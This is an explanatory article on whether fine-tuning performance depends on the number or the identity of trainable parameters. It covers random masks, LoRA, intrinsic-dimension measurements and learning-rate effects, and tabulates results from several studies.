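# Number or identity of trainable parameters: what determines how well fine-tuning works

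## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data, to make it better at a particular task. For example, a laboratory might train a general language model a little longer on maths problems or labelled film reviews. The largest models now have more than a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Changing all of them for every new task takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried changing only some. Changing 1% of them, or far fewer, has often come close to the result of changing them all. One explanation is that only the number of parameters changed matters, so any large enough set will do. The competing explanation is that some parameters, or some parts of the network, are better to change than others.

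### Weights, training signals and small updates

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in matrices, several per layer, and the network computes its output by passing vectors through one layer after another. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, and an optimizer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The gradient gives the direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. A learning rate that is too low leaves the model almost unchanged by the end of training, while one that is too high makes training unstable.

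Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and can change all of them. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the main drawback is that each task produces a complete new copy of the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion parameters.

Most experiments on this subject use one of two training signals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them against a known solution or a set of unit tests, and training makes the correct answers more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. Its objective is the average of v(x, y) − β·KL, where v is the checker's score for answer y to prompt x and the KL term penalizes drift from the output distribution of a reference model. When β is zero, only the expected reward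 remains, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this shorter form. RLVR usually gives the model one score per answer rather than a correction at every token, as SFT does.

The best-known way to train fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues proposed. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is called the rank. Full fine-tuning of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix trains 1,000,000 parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 trains (1,000 + 1,000) × 8 = 16,000.

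Random masking is a cruder method that chooses the trainable weights at random before training starts and keeps all others at their pretrained values. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, select each weight independently with a fixed probability, but only within two kinds of matrices in the attention modules, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, randomly select the same fraction of every block of weights in the model.

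For example, one of their models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 490 million weights. At a density of 1%, 4.9 million of them are trainable and about 485 million are frozen.

### The claim and the older view

In February 2026 Adewuyi and colleagues concluded that performance depends primarily on the number of trainable parameters, which they describe as "effective dimensionality", and not on which parameters are trained. They based this on RLVR runs in which twenty random 1% masks all performed about as well as full fine-tuning. This is surprising because random masks overlap so little. In the running example, a 1% mask selects 4.9 million of 490 million weights, and the number of possible masks has almost 12 million digits. Two independent masks share only about 49,000 weights, three share about 490, and five probably have none in common. If they all work, it can't be because they all contain the same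 small set of essential weights.

Their hypothesis is named in response to an older one. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting values, matches the accuracy of the whole network in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they trained the full network, deleted the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and usually repeated the cycle several times. The winning tickets were 10 to 20% of the original size or smaller. Randomly sampled subnetworks of the same size learned more slowly and ended less accurate, and the winning tickets themselves did far worse when given new random starting values. In a later thesis with the same main title, Frankle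 attributed the success of these subnetworks to the combination of structure and initialization.

On this view, a good sparse subset is rare and has to be searched for. This does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. Frankle and Carbin started from random values and removed the weights outside the ticket. A fine-tuning mask removes no weights, so training starts from the complete pretrained model. Random subnetworks can therefore fail in the 2018 setting while random masks succeed in fine-tuning, without contradiction.

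### A strong form and a weak form

The claim about number and identity can be read in two ways. In the strong form, all subsets of a given size work equally well. In the weak form, most subsets above some size perform within a small margin of full fine-tuning.

A single bad subset refutes the strong form, and Adewuyi and colleagues found that training only the first or only the last layer did worse than training a random mask at the same 1%. This doesn't refute the weak form, because a random draw almost never puts all 4.9 million weights into one layer, so such subsets are a vanishing share of the total. A sizeable failure rate among random draws would count against the weak form. All twenty random draws succeeded, but that only shows, at 95% confidence, that the share of good masks is above about 86%.

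The weak form also leaves open where the threshold lies, which may depend on the model, the task and the training signal. Below the threshold, the choice of weights may matter a great deal. The weak form can come with conditions too. For example, *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) reports that random masks inside the LoRA matrices cut the trainable parameters by up to 87% without loss of performance. According to its theory, targeted selection is unnecessary as long as the sparsity of each layer stays within certain bounds.

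### What "identity" and "size" can mean

In most of the methods, the fine-tuned weights are θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the list of all pretrained weights, z is the short list of numbers that the optimizer may change, and P is a fixed matrix that converts changes in z into changes in the weights. In the running example, θ₀ has 490 million entries and z has 4.9 million. The identity of the trained parameters means whatever P determines, and it can differ in three respects.

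- **Single weights.** Each entry of z controls exactly one weight. This is a mask, and the question is whether it matters which weights it contains.
- **Layers or modules.** The trained numbers may act on early or late layers, on attention matrices, or on the MLP matrices that process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices; Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, note that later variants mostly leave the choice of layers to the user.
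- **Directions.** One entry of z may shift many weights at once in fixed proportions. If those proportions are random, the method is subspace training, which researchers use to measure intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of random directions that recovers 90% of the full score.

An experiment can randomize one aspect of which parameters are trained and hold another fixed. Adewuyi and colleagues choose individual weights at random, but they take 1% from every block, so the mix of layers is the same each time. Their success is therefore evidence about the choice of weights but hardly any about the choice of layers. LoRA does not quite fit the formula, because its two matrices multiply each other. In LoRA, the experimenter chooses which matrices to adapt and at what rank, and training determines the directions.

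Size is equally ambiguous. It can mean the parameter count, 4.9 million in the example, or the dimension of the space in which the model can move. For a mask the two are equal. For LoRA the dimension is slightly lower, r(m + n − r) per matrix instead of r(m + n), because different pairs of A and B give the same product. The gap between the number of dimensions available to training and the number it needs is larger. Adewuyi and colleagues estimate from the gradients of one run that about 44 directions carry nearly all the variance, so their phrase "effective dimensionality" covers two quantities that differ by a factor of about 100,000.

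Parameter counts also stop being comparable across methods when they are very small. Zhu and colleagues use a method called TinyLoRA, which builds each update from fixed random matrices and the main directions of the pretrained weight matrix. Training sets only the coefficients, of which there can be as few as one. That one coefficient can change a whole matrix along directions established in pretraining, whereas a mask of size one changes only a single entry of a single matrix.

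The remaining measure is the number of bits needed to record what fine-tuning changed. If the 4.9 million trained values take 16 bits each, they fill about 9.8 megabytes. The file must also record which weights were trained. For a random mask, the seed of the random number generator is enough to reproduce the positions and takes only a few bytes. An arbitrary hand-picked mask needs a list of positions, which can take up to about 5 megabytes more. The parameter count does not include the bits needed to specify which weights were chosen.

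The experimenter chooses the number of trainable parameters, but the number of bits needed to store the update depends on what the model had to learn. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) defines the rate of an update as the size of the smallest file that, once reloaded into the frozen model, keeps a fixed share (normally 90%) of the gain on held-out data. With LoRA matrices of the same shape (rank 16) and the same amount of training computation, the rate still rose as the training set grew from 2,000 to 32,000 distinct rows. The rates for the same datasets also differed between base models, and sometimes the ranking of the datasets by rate changed too.

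How much information the training data provides can be estimated separately. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a maths run with 10,000 problems and 32 sampled answers for each provides at most about 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per verdict. Even rank-1 LoRA on the 8-billion-weight model in that experiment has 3 million parameters. With so many more parameters than are needed to store the information, it would be unsurprising if it mattered little which ones are trained, at least as far as capacity goes.

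### What a fair test needs

To test whether it matters which parameters are trained, an experiment has to vary the choice while holding the number equal. Ploner and Akbik (2024) did this in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. One of their candidates trains only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs. The architecture fixes the number of bias terms, so they cut the other subsets, both random and selected, to about that size. The same settings do not guarantee equal counts. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 LoRA has 0.25 billion parameters if it covers the attention matrices and 0.49 billion if it covers the MLP matrices. To compare placements, Thinking Machines therefore used rank 256 for attention and rank 128 for MLP, which has 0.24 billion parameters.

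Isolating the effect of size requires applying one selection rule at many parameter counts. Comparing LoRA with bias-only training changes both the number of parameters and their arrangement, so either could explain a difference in score. Xu and Zhang call random masking an idealized baseline for this purpose, because one probability sets the count and the rule assumes almost nothing about the network. They tested it at nine densities, from 10% down to 0.001% of the parameters.

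Both designs fail if all conditions share a learning rate. When only a few weights can change, each has to move further to produce the same change in behaviour, so a rate that suits full fine-tuning leaves a sparse mask undertrained. A sparse mask also tolerates larger steps, because gradient descent is stable as long as the learning rate stays below roughly one over the steepest curvature of the loss, and freezing most of the weights lowers that curvature. Xu and Zhang found optimal rates as high as 0.1 for their sparsest masks, and the other methods diverged at that rate. Earlier work had treated random masks as a weak baseline, and Xu and Zhang credit the better results they got with random masks mainly to the learning rate. Adewuyi and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁴ for the 1% mask of the running example.

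The same problem arises when comparing subsets of equal size. On a sentiment classification task, Ploner and Akbik tuned the learning rate separately for each subset and chose 7 × 10⁻³ for a random subset, 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the bias terms and 10⁻⁴ for the weights with the largest gradients. Any shared rate would have favoured one of the three. The rate that suits the largest-gradient weights, for example, is seventy times too small for the random subset.

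The weak form is a claim about most subsets, so testing it requires some further precautions. Each mask is only one draw, so a test needs several masks, with other sources of randomness held fixed. Adewuyi and colleagues, for example, kept the training seed constant and changed only the mask seed. The task must also leave room for improvement, because every subset looks adequate when full fine-tuning barely beats the pretrained model. Finally, the learning-rate search has to be wide enough. Ploner and Akbik repeated a search over a larger range whenever the best value fell at the edge, except for the smallest random subsets. For those, the best value was 0.1, the highest they tried, so the limited search may explain part of these subsets' poor performance.

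## Random-projection measurements of intrinsic dimension

Of the three meanings of parameter identity, direction is the easiest to randomize completely. Subspace training does this to measure a task's intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for networks that start from random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to pretrained language models and found that, on a small task, training about 200 numbers could bring one model to 90% of the score it gets from full fine-tuning. Researchers still rely on this result. *Neural Thickets* (2026), for example, cites it as a sign that adapting a model to a new task is a low-dimensional problem.

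### How the measurement works

The weights are again θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ holds the D starting weights and z holds the d trained numbers. P is a D × d matrix of random numbers, so each column is one random direction. The measurement has five steps.

1. Draw P and scale each column to length one. Random columns with millions of entries are almost exactly perpendicular to each other, so d columns give d separate directions.
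2. Set z to zero, so that training starts at θ₀. In fine-tuning, θ₀ is the pretrained model.
3. At each training step, compute the gradient for all D weights, multiply it by the transpose of P to get the gradient for z, and update only z.
4. Repeat the whole training run for larger and larger d, and record the score each time.
5. Take the smallest d whose score is at least 90% of what ordinary training of all the weights achieves. This number is d90.

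A toy problem from Li and colleagues shows why training in a few random directions can be enough. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These are only ten conditions, so from any solution the weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of them. Training in ten random directions gives ten equations in ten unknowns, which almost always have a solution. With nine directions, there is almost never a solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, and it would still be 10 if each group had a million weights.

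The threshold is 90% because a threshold of 100% gave erratic results. The dimension needed to fully match the baseline was close to D when the baseline was very well tuned, but much lower when restricting training to a subspace happened to reduce overfitting and raise the score slightly.

The main practical obstacle is the size of P. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019 with roughly 350 million weights, a dense P with d = 1,000 takes up 1.42 terabytes. (Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021), in the conference version of the paper, also give 1.32 terabytes, which they calculate from 330 million weights at 4 bytes per entry.) The Fastfood transform avoids storing this matrix. It puts z through a chain of cheap operations that together act almost like a matrix of random Gaussian numbers:

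- flip the signs of randomly chosen entries;
- mix all the entries with a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones that a computer can apply very fast;
- shuffle the entries;
- multiply each entry by its own random number;
- mix them with the Hadamard matrix again.

One pass of Fastfood turns d numbers into d new ones, so the program repeats it with fresh random numbers until all D weights have values. Memory use grows with D instead of D × d, and computing time grows with D log d. For D = 60 million and d = 600,000, Li and colleagues estimated that a forward and backward pass would take 4,399 seconds with a dense projection matrix P and 0.8 seconds with Fastfood.

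### Networks trained from scratch

Li and colleagues first tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 199,210 weights and a d90 of about 750, or 0.4% of the number of weights. LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights, had a d90 of 290. Across twenty fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, d90 differed by a factor of only 1.33. As in the toy problem, the extra weights gave the networks more freedom without adding conditions they had to satisfy.

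Harder problems needed more dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, d90 was 9,000 for a fully connected network and 2,900 for LeNet. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, a network of 1.24 million weights was still below the threshold at d = 500,000, scoring 34.3% against 55.5% for ordinary training. When the researchers shuffled the MNIST labels, so that the network could only memorize them, d90 rose from 750 to 190,000. Whether intrinsic dimension is low therefore depends on the task and the network.

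The random draw mattered little in these experiments, which is the most relevant finding for the question of number against identity. Li and colleagues ran three trainings at each dimension for the twenty digit networks. Solution quality varied little between projections but changed a lot with the dimension. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing more finely on artificial loss surfaces, including a bowl with 128 steep directions that was flat in all others. On this bowl, the share of random subspaces that contained a good enough solution rose from 10% to 90% within about 12 dimensions, around a midpoint of 114. Neither the midpoint nor the width changed much when the full space grew from 1,024 to 16,384 dimensions. The weak form of the claim therefore holds almost perfectly for random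 directions in this setting, since nearly every draw works above the threshold and nearly none works below it.

The threshold is much harder to predict. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues fixed the curvature of the loss surface and the distance to the best solution, and changed only the direction of that solution. The number of random directions needed varied by a factor of up to 37. Model size and the shape of the loss are therefore not enough to predict how many parameters will suffice.

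### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, on two tasks in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which consists of questions from Quora, has about 363,000. For each model and task, they ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. The projection included the new classification layer on top of the model, so d counts every trainable parameter.

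They used both the plain method described above and a layer-scaled version, which also trains a multiplier for each layer to scale that layer's random changes. The multipliers count towards d, so a model with m layers has d − m numbers left for z.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-scaled | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
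| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large can be adapted to MRPC with 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte. It needed only about four times as many dimensions for QQP, which has about a hundred times as many training examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues also used intrinsic dimension to derive a bound on generalization error that does not grow with the size of the model.

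To find out where these low values come from, they pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 updates and measured d90 on six tasks after every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily on all six, although pretraining never used data from these tasks. The threshold for each checkpoint was 90% of that checkpoint's own fully fine-tuned score, so d90 fell even though the threshold rose as the model improved. Throughout pretraining, d90 was lower for easy tasks, such as classifying Yelp reviews, than for ANLI, a set of inference problems that its creators designed to fool language models. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because they used one fixed learning rate above 10,000 dimensions, and a badly chosen rate makes d90 look larger than it is.

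*The Goldilocks Zone* reports that intrinsic dimension also depends on the starting weights in networks trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the interpretation that, in fine-tuning, d90 measures how much is left to learn after pretraining.

Across 18 public models of up to three billion weights (T5-3B), larger models also tended to have lower d90 on MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources for the ideal experiment, which would vary size and keep the pretraining method fixed, so they compared existing models that also differ in training data and method. Among models of around 100 million weights, RoBERTa's pretraining gave lower values than the alternatives, so size is not the only cause. As an exception to the trend, BERT-Large needed more dimensions on MRPC than BERT-Base with the plain method, and only layer scaling reversed the order.

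### What 90% of a score is worth

The 90% rule is less strict than it sounds. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches 85% accuracy with all its weights trainable, which puts the threshold at 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. On MRPC, a model that always gives the more common answer scores about 68.4%. I infer this baseline from *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023), where several models that had learned nothing useful all scored exactly 68.38%. Full fine-tuning in the example is 16.6 points above the baseline and the threshold is 8.1 points above it, so a model at d90 has made only about half of the progress. If full fine-tuning reached less than 76% on this task, the threshold would fall below the baseline and d90 would be meaningless.

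On QQP, BERT-Base can reach the 90% threshold with all twelve encoder layers, which contain most of its weights, frozen during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained only the word embeddings and the classifier, and the model scored 84.5%. Full fine-tuning scored 91.1%, which would put the threshold at 82.0%.

A higher target score can also require far more dimensions. Li and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet with 280,000 weights on CIFAR-10. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of the score of LeNet, a weaker network, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher score. The intrinsic dimension of the same network on the same data therefore differs by a factor of ten or more, depending on the baseline.

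Cheng and colleagues found a similar dependence with a different criterion, which counts a run as successful when its training loss comes close to that of a fully trained network. On a small image network, switching the optimizer from AdamW to plain gradient descent with momentum raised the required dimension by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Changing the permitted gap in loss by a factor of 20 changed the required dimension by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. The choice of reference run mattered more than either. A ResNet-18 with 11 million weights first appeared to need about 6,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10. When the researchers trained the reference network with a protocol that matched the subspace runs, its loss fell, and none of the dimensions they had tried was enough. With more training data and equal tuning for both methods, subspace training matched the test accuracy of full training (90.3% against 90.0%),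 but it used 1,048,576 dimensions, or 9.4% of the number of weights.

A d90 value is therefore useful for comparing tasks or models under one protocol, but it does not give the number of parameters at which restricted training matches full fine-tuning.

### Random directions are not subsets of weights

Each trained number in a random projection moves every weight in the model, so these experiments test something different from the work on sparse masks they are often cited alongside. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026), which applies the method to networks that predict the properties of materials, says that it "does not identify a sparse subset of model parameters". Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that the two problems are related, since restricting the projection matrix P to zeros and ones would turn the search for intrinsic dimension into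 a search for a sparse set of weights. But a random mask is a much more special choice than a random subspace, because it lines up exactly with individual weights.

Ten random directions almost surely solve the toy problem with ten groups of 100 weights, but ten individual weights solve it only if there is one in each group, which happens in about one in 2,600 random draws. With about 65 randomly chosen weights, several times the intrinsic dimension, the chance of having at least one in every group reaches 99%. Training all 100 weights in the first group never works, because it cannot change the other nine sums. So the d90 of 207 for RoBERTa-Large does not imply that training 207 randomly chosen weights would work.

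*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) makes the opposite error of using intrinsic dimension as proof that sparse training must fail. In OLMo-1B, a model with 1.28 billion weights, 8,192 trainable weights capture on average only 6.4 millionths of the subspace in which fine-tuning takes place. The paper concludes that training so few individual weights is always worse than a low-rank update of whole layers, whichever weights one picks.

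The calculation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the same is true of random projections. A random subspace of 774 dimensions in RoBERTa-Large contains on average about two millionths of the squared length of any given update, including the one full fine-tuning would have made. Training in that subspace nevertheless reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score on QQP. It does so by finding a different solution that lies in the subspace, and pretrained models seem to have a great many such solutions. Experiments are needed to determine whether training 8,192 single weights can also reach one.

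### What happens when the directions are not random

Training in a random subspace gives only an upper bound on the number of dimensions a task needs, since a better-chosen subspace may work with fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues thought the true values were probably much lower than their estimates.

The layer-scaled version gives a first hint that it matters where in the network the changes happen. In the plain version, the random changes are of similar size in all layers, and training cannot concentrate them where they help most. The multipliers allow it to do so. If location made no difference, adding them should not have helped at all, but seven of the eight values in the table fell, and one, RoBERTa-Large on QQP, stayed the same. Neighbouring values in the table, such as 1,200, 1,389 and 1,608, are about 16% apart, which suggests that the search could not resolve finer differences. Four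 of the seven improvements are no larger than one such step, which is too small to mean much. The other three are reductions of 35% to 58%.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. They fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way for 32 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved the weights after each one. For each of the 12 encoder layers, they stacked the 32 saved versions into a matrix and used a singular value decomposition to extract its principal directions, which account for most of the variation among the versions. They then started again from the pretrained model and trained it only along these directions, 32 per layer and 384 in total. For MNLI, the largest dataset, they used 64 per layer.

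The next table gives percentage scores for MRPC and the average over the eight tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average mixes accuracies with correlation scores.

| What changes in the encoder | BERT, MRPC | BERT, average | RoBERTa, MRPC | RoBERTa, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 84.5 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Nothing | 69.7 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 57.0 |
| Random directions | 70.8 | 72.5 | 68.4 | 71.1 |
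| Directions from a fine-tuning run | 84.3 | 81.2 | 87.2 | 84.4 |

With 384 dimensions in both cases, directions from the fine-tuning run closed more than 90% of the average gap between a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning, while random directions closed about a fifth of it for BERT and half for RoBERTa. This is compatible with the earlier measurements. Aghajanyan and colleagues needed at least 1,608 random directions to get BERT-Base to 90% on MRPC, so 384 should be too few. Random directions work when there are enough of them, and well-chosen directions can work with fewer.

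Several features of the experiment make the learned subspace look smaller and more useful than it is. The directions come from a finished fine-tuning run, so Zhang and colleagues had to solve the task in the full space before they could solve it in the small one. The results were also unstable until they averaged 16 separately initialized copies of z, which leaves the number of dimensions at 384 but raises the number of trained values to 6,144. The embeddings and the classifier stayed fully trainable as well, and in BERT-Base the weights outside the encoder number about 25 million. However, training those weights with the encoder frozen achieved little, and adding a few hundred well-chosen directions inside the encoder raised BERT's average by 11 points.

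Zhang and colleagues tested how much the result depends on having already solved the task. They built a shared subspace from one fine-tuned checkpoint for each of the eight tasks, which gives eight directions per layer. BERT fine-tuned in this subspace averaged 82.5, as good as full fine-tuning. When they left out the checkpoint for the task being tested, the average dropped to 76.5, still above the 70.8 for eight random directions. So part of the benefit comes from having already fine-tuned on the same task, and part comes from directions that are useful for several language tasks.

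Zhang and colleagues also examined which weights the learned directions change. Random directions spread the changes evenly, while learned directions changed a small number of weights in every layer far more than the rest. The researchers call these individual weights outlier dimensions, and they occur in many parts of the network, including the attention matrices and the normalization layers. The researchers set every weight whose change was at least three standard deviations from the mean to zero, about 0.3% of the encoder, and then fine-tuned the whole model. BERT's accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.5% to 68.4%, the score for guessing. Setting the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero left it at 84.5%.

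This is strong evidence that a few weights matter more than others in the finished model, but it does not show that fine-tuning has to change those weights. Setting a weight to zero destroys what pretraining stored there, while freezing it preserves that information. A direct test would freeze the outlier weights, train the others, and compare the result with freezing an equal number of random weights.

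### Measurements on newer models

The most often quoted numbers for intrinsic dimension come from models released in 2018 and 2019. Random-projection measurements on recent language models are scarce, partly because they take a lot of compute. Even if the projection matrix P isn't stored, every training step must compute the gradient for all the weights, and measuring a single d90 value takes a series of training runs.

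Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the language model bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They kept its word embeddings fixed and applied the random projection to the other 413,314 weights. Half of the runs reached the target loss at 1,792 dimensions with Gaussian random directions, and at 2,560 with a structured map based on Hadamard matrices. These thresholds are 0.43% and 0.62% of the projected weights, compared with 14% to 32% for the two small image networks that started from random weights. The difference is consistent with the view that pretraining lowers intrinsic dimension, although the tasks and architectures also differ. The kind of random map can also shift the threshold, here by a factor of 1.4.

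Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied Google's open Gemma-3 language models with 1 and 4 billion weights. They used LoRA instead of random projection, which they describe as "challenging and sub-optimal for larger models". They trained 20 to 30 LoRA configurations of increasing size on grade-school maths problems and recorded the smallest parameter count that reached a fixed training accuracy. The 4-billion-weight model needed about 1.5 to 2.6 million parameters when the training answers contained good step-by-step reasoning, and 5.2 billion when they contained only the final result. The second figure exceeds the size of the model itself because LoRA at full rank trains two full-sized matrices for each original one. Replacing half of the good reasoning chains with incorrect ones raised the requirement from 2 million to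 257 million.

Neither of these figures can be compared with the 207 for RoBERTa-Large, because LoRA learns its own directions, the configurations differ in both rank and choice of layers, and the target is a training accuracy common to all the datasets rather than 90% of a model's own best score. They do show that the same model on the same problems can need a thousand times more parameters when the training answers are less helpful, so the number needed depends on the training data as well as the model. It also depends on how the trained parameters connect to the weights. *Neural Thickets* cites a 2026 result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning with only 13 trained parameters, far fewer than the number found in any random-projection measurement on a language model.

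## Random against selected weights in supervised fine-tuning

A mask, unlike a random projection, directly tests the choice of individual weights. The usual experiment trains the weights selected by two masks of equal size, one random and one based on a selection rule, and compares the scores. The result depends heavily on whether the random mask has its own learning rate.

### Selection rules and the random control

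The simplest selection rule, BitFit, trains only the bias terms, so it needs no data to choose which weights to train. Bias terms make up 0.066% of the weights in OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, and 0.014% in OPT-13b, which has 13 billion.

Fisher masks use gradients from the task's own data. For each of N labelled training examples, a backward pass through the pretrained model gives the gradient of log p(yₙ | xₙ), the log-probability of the correct answer, for every weight. The score of weight i is the average square of its gradient:

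Fᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ (∂ log p(yₙ | xₙ) / ∂θᵢ)²

These scores approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. A high score means that a small change to the weight alters the model's predictions a lot. The mask keeps the k weights with the highest scores.

Difference pruning starts with a full fine-tuning run under a penalty on large changes. It then keeps the weights that changed most and resets the others to their pretrained values. One variant also resets the selected weights and retrains them alone. This variant is the closest equivalent to the search that Frankle and Carbin used to find winning tickets. It saves no training computation, because the full run comes first.

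The random control selects the same number of weights at random. Most of these weights have much smaller gradients than those in a Fisher mask, so if both masks use the same learning rate, the Fisher mask may score higher only because its training got further in the time available.

### Random masks on models of three sizes

Xu and Zhang tested random masks on OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. They used eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, plus the sentiment task SST-2 and the reading-comprehension tasks SQuAD and DROP. For each task, they used 1,000 examples for training, 500 for choosing the learning rate and up to 1,000 for the final test. The masks covered only the query and value matrices in the attention modules, the same matrices that LoRA adapted. Xu and Zhang chose the learning rate separately for each method and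 task from the six powers of ten between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹, and averaged each score over three runs.

The table gives the average score over the eleven tasks (accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD and DROP).

| What is trained | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random mask, 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random mask, 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
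| Random mask, 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

With 0.1% of the weights trainable, random masks matched full fine-tuning and LoRA on all three models. At 0.01%, the smallest model began to perform worse, and at 0.001%, only the largest model scored within a point of full fine-tuning.

Differences of about a point mean little here. On OPT-13b, the 10% mask averaged 76.57 and the 5% mask 75.49, but the whole difference comes from one small task, CB, on which the 10% mask scored 89.3 and the 5% mask 76.2. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the score 63.5 recurs across methods and on all three models, which suggests these models always give the more common answer. SQuAD is more informative. On OPT-125m, full fine-tuning scored 62.4 on SQuAD, the 0.1% mask 61.6, the 0.01% mask 55.7 and the 0.001% mask 41.9. On OPT-13b, full fine-tuning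 scored 87.3 and the 0.001% mask 86.0.

On SST-2 with OPT-13b, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, 10⁻⁴ for a 1% mask, 10⁻³ for 0.1%, 10⁻² for 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for 0.001%, so it rose tenfold with each tenfold cut in the number of trainable weights. Xu and Zhang tried no rate higher than 10⁻¹, which was the best one for OPT-13b at 0.001% on nine of the eleven tasks, so a wider search might have closed some of the remaining gap.

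The results carried over to another model family. On Llama2-7b, with four tasks and a finer search, fine-tuning with the 0.001% mask scored within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning on WiC (which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), slightly higher on SST-2 and COPA, and 2.9 points lower on RTE, an inference task.

Xu and Zhang also tested structured masks, which train whole columns of the query and value matrices instead of scattered entries. These masks had the same number of weights as the random ones and a separate learning-rate search. On OPT-13b at 0.001%, structured masks averaged 71.47 and random masks 75.15. This again refutes the strong form of the claim, since the two kinds of subset had equal size and used the same matrices but scored differently. However, three tasks (CB, BoolQ and MultiRC) account for about 94% of the gap, and structured masks scored 1.6 points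 higher than random ones on SQuAD and DROP.

### Density or absolute count

The next table sorts the same experiments by the number of weights in each mask and shows how far each average lies above or below full fine-tuning of the same model. The density is in brackets.

| Weights trained | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 | −1.77 (0.01%) | −3.48 (0.001%) | |
| About 64,000 | −0.27 (0.05%) | −0.67 (0.005%) | |
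| About 130,000 | −0.30 (0.1%) | +0.18 (0.01%) | −0.67 (0.001%) |
| About 640,000 | +0.59 (0.5%) | +0.84 (0.05%) | +0.35 (0.005%) |

The number of trained weights predicts these results much better than the density does. At a density of 0.001%, the three models fell short of full fine-tuning by 5.3, 3.5 and 0.7 points. At about 130,000 trained weights, all three were within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning, although their densities differed by a factor of 100. With 1,000 training examples, the threshold seems to lie in the tens of thousands of weights for all three models.

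The number of trainable weights is still only a rough guide to performance. With about 13,000 trainable weights, OPT-1.3b lost more than OPT-125m on average but less on SQuAD (3.6 points against 6.7).

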